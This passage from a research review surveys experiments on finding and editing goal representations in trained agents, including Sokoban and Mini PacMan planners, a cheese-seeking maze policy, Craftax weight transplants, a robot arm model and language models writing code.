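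In the 24-block non-recurrent ResNet that Bush and colleagues trained, probes for box pushes became more accurate up to about the tenth block, and probes for the agent's own moves up to about the sixteenth. This suggests that the network plans the box routes first and then the agent's moves, which fits the priority of box plans in DRC(3,3).

In one example, the ResNet's early layers sent two boxes to the same target and later layers redirected one of them. Probes were more accurate in later blocks, but edits worked very well at the first block, perhaps because later blocks could still build on an early change. However, in two of the four examples shown, the network had no successful plan by the tenth block. Bush and colleagues call the ResNet evidence preliminary in their conference slides.

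Recurrence is therefore not necessary for this kind of planning, though it helps. Anokhin and colleagues compared recurrent and non-recurrent agents of various depths, and the recurrent ones performed better in every setting they tested.

### A DRC agent in Mini PacMan

Bush and colleagues also trained a new DRC(3,3) on Mini PacMan, a game played in 13×13 mazes with no boxes to push. The player earns 1 point for eating food, 2 for a power pill and 5 for a ghost. Ghosts normally chase the player, but for 20 turns after the player eats a power pill, they flee and the player can eat them.

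The agent-approach labels used in Sokoban cover the rest of the episode. They worked there but were hard to read from the hidden state here. This is unsurprising, because the player must eventually visit every square with food, and the ghosts' movements soon make a long plan out of date. Labels that covered only the next 16 steps worked better. Probes could predict from the activations at a single square whether the agent would soon visit it, but they needed the surrounding squares to predict the direction of approach well. The network may store only which squares the agent will visit, or it may also store the directions, spread over neighbouring positions.

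In the decoded examples, the plans are connected paths that develop over several steps, as in Sokoban. But they usually extend forward from the player to something nearby, such as a pill or an edible ghost, whereas Sokoban plans grow from both ends and cover the rest of the level. Large parts of the decoded plans also change as the game goes on. Bush and colleagues describe this as forward planning with a changing horizon. Because the horizon changes, the fixed limit of 16 steps only approximates what the network plans, which may partly explain the fairly low probe scores. These results come from probes alone, with no edits to test whether the agent follows the paths.

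The most interesting detail for the question of goals is that the same network seems to plan paths to pills at some times and to ghosts at others, depending on whether the ghosts are edible. This could mean that one route planner accepts different destinations, or that pills and edible ghosts each start paths through their own filters, as targets do in the FAR.AI network. We cannot tell which without studying the weights. Training also rewarded reaching both destinations, so even a general route planner would have been tested here only on goals it had practised.

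Training on Mini PacMan also doesn't test whether the Sokoban planner could serve another goal, because the network learned the new game from scratch. The same is true of the separate agents that Guez and colleagues trained on Mini PacMan, on simple navigation and on a game of collecting keys to open boxes. DRC(3,3) did well on all of these tasks, which shows that the architecture can learn many tasks, but nobody has shown that the planning weights from one can be reused for another.

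## What happened when researchers tried to change goals inside other trained agents?

Edits to the Sokoban agent's next target had almost no effect, but researchers have had more success with some other trained agents. They have moved a goal to a new place and made agents switch between goals learned in training. None of them gave an agent a new kind of goal while leaving its planning unchanged, as the new-goal test requires.

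### A maze agent that follows an edited target

Mini, Grietzer and colleagues studied a maze-solving agent trained to find a piece of cheese, using a network with 3.5 million parameters and 15 convolutional layers (*Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network*, 2023). During training, the cheese always appeared in the 5×5 area at the top right. When the cheese was elsewhere, the agent sometimes found it and sometimes headed for the top right instead. In about 5,200 mazes where the routes to the cheese and the top right diverged, the agent reached the cheese 71.4% of the time.

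The network has 128 channels about halfway through, each a 16×16 grid. The researchers inspected these and found 11 with high activations where the cheese was. To check whether the network uses these 11 channels, they replaced the channels' activations with those from another maze. The agent's most likely move at the fork changed in 40% of 200 mazes when the cheese was somewhere else in the other maze, but in only 11% when it was in the same place. The channels therefore influence the agent mainly, but not only, through the cheese's location.

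They then edited one of these channels, number 55, by hand. They set a single activation, out of 32,768 at that stage of the network, to +5.5 at a place they chose. They had found this value by trial and error on one maze. In many mazes, the agent then walked towards the chosen place and ignored the real cheese.

To measure the effect, they calculated how likely the edited agent was to walk straight to the chosen square. If the shortest path has $n$ steps and the network gives the correct move at step $i$ a probability of $p_i$, the score is

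$$P = (p_1\, p_2 \cdots p_n)^{1/n}.$$

Taking the $n$th root stops distant squares from scoring lower just because their paths have more steps. On 13×13 mazes, the average score was 0.647 for editing channel 55 and 0.695 for editing all 11 channels. These scores reflect the probability of each move, not how often the agent reaches the square. If each move on a 20-step path had a probability of 0.695, the agent would follow the whole path less than once in 1,000 attempts, though it would reach the square more often than that because it could also arrive by a detour.

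The edit worked less well the farther the chosen square was from the route between the start, at the bottom left, and the top-right corner. The unedited agent seldom goes to such squares either, and the edit raised the average score at every distance. Later layers may partly explain why the edit worked less well far from the route. *Localizing goal misgeneralization in a maze solving policy*, which studied the same network, found that many channels in the last convolutional layer indicate which way to walk. When the cheese is outside the top-right area, these channels often indicate the way to the top right instead. The agent may therefore not go to the cheese even when the middle of the network represents its location correctly.

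Putting real cheese on a square attracted the agent more strongly than either edit, so other parts of the network probably carry the cheese's location too. The researchers removed the real cheese before measuring the scores, so the scores measure how well an edit attracts the agent when no real cheese is present. Only the individual examples show the agent ignoring real cheese.

The maze agent partly passes this record test. The edit changes the goal's location but not the kind of goal, because the agent still walks to wherever the cheese seems to be. Mini and colleagues could also shift the balance between the agent's two learned goals. When they subtracted the change in activations that the cheese causes, the agent often behaved as if there were no cheese. When they added the change caused by opening a path to the far top-right corner, the agent was more likely to go there. The reverse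 edits did not shift the balance, so neither change in activations can be used to both strengthen and weaken a goal.

The network's design probably helps explain why this worked. The maze network receives the picture only at its first layer, so an edit halfway through changes the input to every later layer. In DRC(3,3), later layers would also receive the unchanged picture, which would contradict the edit. The maze agent also has only one object to reach and no boxes to coordinate. Mini and colleagues looked for goals, not for a plan of future moves, so their result does not show that editing a goal makes an agent plan a route to the new destination.

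### Switching between keys and a gem

The maze agent has one object to find. *How does an agent with multiple goals choose a target*, a summary of a master's thesis at the University of Cape Town, describes similar experiments in Heist, a game with several objects. The agent has to collect a blue, a green and a red key, in that order, to open the locks on the way to a gem. The researcher put the three keys and the gem in separate arms of a cross-shaped maze without locks, so the agent could go straight to any of them. It still went to the blue key 93% of the time.

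The researcher then added the same number to every activation in a convolutional layer:

| Layer | Added to every activation | Object the agent collected |
|---|---|---|
| conv4a | 0 | Blue key, 93% |
| conv4a | +4.8 | Green key, 94% |
| conv4a | −5.8 | Red key, 52% |
| conv2a | +0.3 | Red key, 75% |

Such a crude edit can work because the same channels respond to all four objects, at different strengths. During normal play, strongly negative activations mark the parts of the maze that the agent still has to visit, and they rise towards zero as it collects each object. Adding a positive number makes the activations look like those from later in the game, when the agent should be heading for the green key. This doesn't explain why adding a negative number sends the agent to the red key.

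A more precise edit supports this account. When the researcher set the activations in three arms of the maze to zero, the agent went to the remaining arm every time, although nothing blocked the others. It also avoided the zeroed arms after the objects changed places, so the edit acts on locations, not kinds of object.

The uniform additions change both what the agent fetches and where it goes, while the cheese edit changes only where it goes. But the agent had already been trained to fetch all four objects, and the researcher had to try a range of numbers to find the right ones to add. Unlike setting activations to zero, large additions also push them outside their normal range, so the agent may be switching objects through a different mechanism from the one it uses in normal play.

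The closest equivalent in Sokoban would be to edit L2H7, the channel that marks unsolved boxes and targets, so that an empty target looks filled. If the agent then left that target empty, the channel would be part of how it tracks what remains to be done.

### Craftax: failed steering and successful transplants

Wentworth's idea of retargeting a system's search inspired the experiment in *Can we change the goals of a toy RL agent*. The agent was a transformer, the kind of network behind most language models, and had about 5 million parameters. It trained for 1 billion steps on Craftax, where it earned rewards for many achievements, such as gathering materials, making tools and fighting monsters.

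The researcher first looked for a record of the agent's current goal by training linear probes to predict its next achievement, the next item it would gather or craft, and the next square it would interact with. The probes were accurate, but no more so than probes on the raw observation. Adding the probes' vectors to the activations did not make the agent pursue other goals.

The researcher concluded that the agent does not seem to represent explicit goals. The probe scores are weak evidence for this because the observation usually makes it obvious what to do next, so even if the agent stored its next goal, a probe could read it perfectly and still not beat the baseline. The failed steering is stronger evidence, though in Sokoban such probe edits understated how much the network used its plan.

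Changing the weights was more successful. The researcher trained copies of the agent for another 50 million steps, each with a single reward, such as for killing cows, making torches or placing stone on water. A penalty on weight changes kept most weights close to their old values. The researcher then moved only the most-changed weights into the original agent. Moving between 500 and 50,000 weights, or 0.01% to 1% of the total, was enough for the original agent to match the fully retrained copy on the new reward.

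The transplanted weights seem to be specific to particular tasks. When the researcher repeated the extra training five times with the same reward but different levels, many of the same weights changed the most each time. Training to hunt zombies and training to hunt skeletons also changed many of the same weights, as one would expect of similar tasks. When the original agent received the weights for two tasks at once, it usually pursued both.

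The researcher thinks the agent has partly retargetable reflexes but no long-range reasoning that could be redirected to a new goal. Training on coal, for example, may only strengthen habits that already help the agent find coal. Each task has its own set of goal weights, and no common set could direct the agent to any goal. All the tasks were also already useful in normal play, so the method may not work for an arbitrary goal.

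The transplants do not pass the new-goal test either, because the new weights came from 50 million steps of extra training, and some may encode new skills. But the method would be more informative in Sokoban, where researchers already know what many of the weights do. One could retrain DRC(3,3) to keep boxes off the targets, with the same penalty on changes, and see which weights changed. If the filters that start and stop paths changed while the extension kernels found by Taufeeque and colleagues stayed the same, that would be good evidence of a reusable planner.

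### An unfinished transplant between key collectors

*Looking for goal representations in an RL agent* describes a simpler setting for transplanting a goal. A small network controls an agent on a 4×4 grid with three keys and a moving obstacle. For a short period, the agent earns nearly 1 point for picking up the blue key and 0.1 for either of the others. Then the purple key becomes the valuable one, and training keeps alternating between the two.

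After an initial learning phase, the agent usually scored between 0.9 and 0.95 on the current colour by the end of each period. Results were similar across ten random seeds. At the start of training, the agent needed more than one period to reach such scores, so it must later have kept something useful for both colours when the reward changed.

The researcher saved a copy of the network at the end of each period and planned to find the part that holds the goal. The researcher hoped to edit this part so that the agent would collect a colour it had never trained on. If that failed, the plan was to move the goal part from a copy that collects one colour into a copy that collects another. The write-up lists both as next steps and reports no results for either, so this experiment gives no evidence on whether a goal can be moved between networks.

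The fast switching is only weak evidence that the goal is a separate part of the network, because the agent's key preference might change through a few weights near the output or through small changes throughout the network. The Craftax results make a transplant seem feasible, since a small share of the weights was enough there, but exchanging blue for purple would only switch between two goals the agent had already learned.

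### Models that take instructions

Some newer experiments use models that receive their goal as text, separately from the scene. *Editing the Goal* (Perales Valdes and Garg, 2026) studies $\pi_{0.5}$, which controls a simulated robot arm using camera images and a written instruction. One instruction was to pick up the bowl on the stove, and another was to pick up the bowl on the wooden cabinet. The researchers kept the text of the first instruction but changed the model's activations at the word "stove" to resemble those for "wooden cabinet".

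The simplest method replaced the activations at that word with those from the other instruction. The robot then completed the other task in all 10 attempts, both in this scene and in the reverse one. Adding the average difference between the two words as a fixed vector worked in 5 to 9 out of 10 attempts, or 8 to 10 at double strength. Random vectors of the same size never worked.

Perales Valdes and Garg also used sparse autoencoders to change only selected features of the word, but the results were inconsistent. Changing 16 features per word redirected the robot from stove to cabinet in 20 out of 20 attempts, but from cabinet to stove in 8. With a larger set of features, the two numbers were reversed.

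The edits also had to come early in the model's 18 layers, numbered 0 to 17. Edits to the goal word worked up to about layer 6 when the instructions differed in the object's location, and up to layer 2 when they differed in the object itself. Replacing the activations for the whole instruction and the camera images worked up to layer 13. By the middle layers, the model has evidently copied the goal elsewhere, so editing the word alone no longer works.

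A language model rereads its goal repeatedly as it writes code. In *Goal Encoding in LLMs*, Sen Sharma, Todd and colleagues (2026) gave such a model a list of two to four small tasks, such as checking a list for palindromes. Attention heads fetch information from earlier text, and the researchers identified 250 that help carry the next task to later layers. Partway through the list, they made these heads read the task description from a different prompt. The model then wrote code for the other prompt's next task about 94% of the time, even when the two prompts asked for different programming languages.

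Sen Sharma and colleagues conclude that the model repeatedly works out its goal from the prompt and the code written so far, rather than carrying a fixed goal forward. The Sokoban agent DRC(3,3) is similar, and in both networks, rereading the input could overwrite an edited record of the goal. In the language model, though, the goal passes through a limited set of attention heads, and the same goal can produce Python or C++, whereas the Sokoban agent's target filters start paths directly.

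A goal can be hard to edit even in a model trained on a wide range of tasks. In *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*, Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026) had a language model walk to a goal square on a grid written as text. Probes could read the goal's approximate location from the model's activations. The researchers then inserted activations from a version of the grid with the goal or the agent elsewhere. Inserting them at one layer did not change the model's move in any of 456 runs, but inserting them at all layers always changed it.

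Arghal and colleagues suggest that the goal information is spread across several layers. They tested layers 7, 15 and 23, so the edits may also have come too late, as they did for the goal word in the robot model. In either case, researchers may be able to read a goal with a probe at a layer where editing does not change it.

### Why training on several goals could create a goal input

Let $x$ be what the agent observes and $g$ the goal that earns reward in the current episode. If $g$ varies between episodes, the best move in the same position depends on $g$, so a network that computes only $\pi(a \mid x)$, the probability of each move $a$ given the observation, cannot do well on every goal. A network that does well on every goal has to compute $\pi(a \mid x, g)$, which requires information about $g$. If $g$ never changes, computing $\pi(a \mid x)$ is enough.

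A network could still learn a separate planner for each goal, but sharing one planner would take fewer weights. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a planner needs 300,000 weights and adapting it to each goal takes another 5,000. Ten separate planners would need 3 million weights, while a shared planner with ten adaptations would need 350,000. The recurrent layers of DRC(3,3) have about 446,000 weights, so only the shared version would fit. With one goal, the shared design would need 305,000 weights instead of 300,000, so it would save nothing.

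The Craftax agent does many tasks, but its goal $g$ is as constant as the Sokoban agent's because the same list of achievements earns rewards in every episode. This may be why it did not form a goal input. The key collector's $g$ does change, but nothing in the observation shows which colour is currently valuable. It therefore cannot have a goal input, and training has to change its weights at every switch.

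The robot model receives $g$ in its instruction but relies on the instruction only when necessary. In one set of tasks, it succeeded in 61 out of 100 attempts with no instruction, presumably because the scene often made the task clear. Perales Valdes and Garg had to choose scenes where the instruction mattered. Training would therefore need to pair the same scene with different goals to encourage a model to use a goal input.

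*Emergent temporal abstractions in autoregressive models enable hierarchical reinforcement learning* (2025) describes networks that learned to predict agents' moves without being given the agents' goals. To predict the moves, the networks had to infer the goal, and they came to represent it in their activations. By applying a sequence of controllers to these activations, the researchers could make agents that combined several goals in ways that had not occurred in training. This goes further than switching between learned goals, although the individual goals in each combination had still appeared in training.

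In Sokoban training, $x$ includes the target squares and $g$ never changes, so a separate input for $g$ would not have increased the network's reward.
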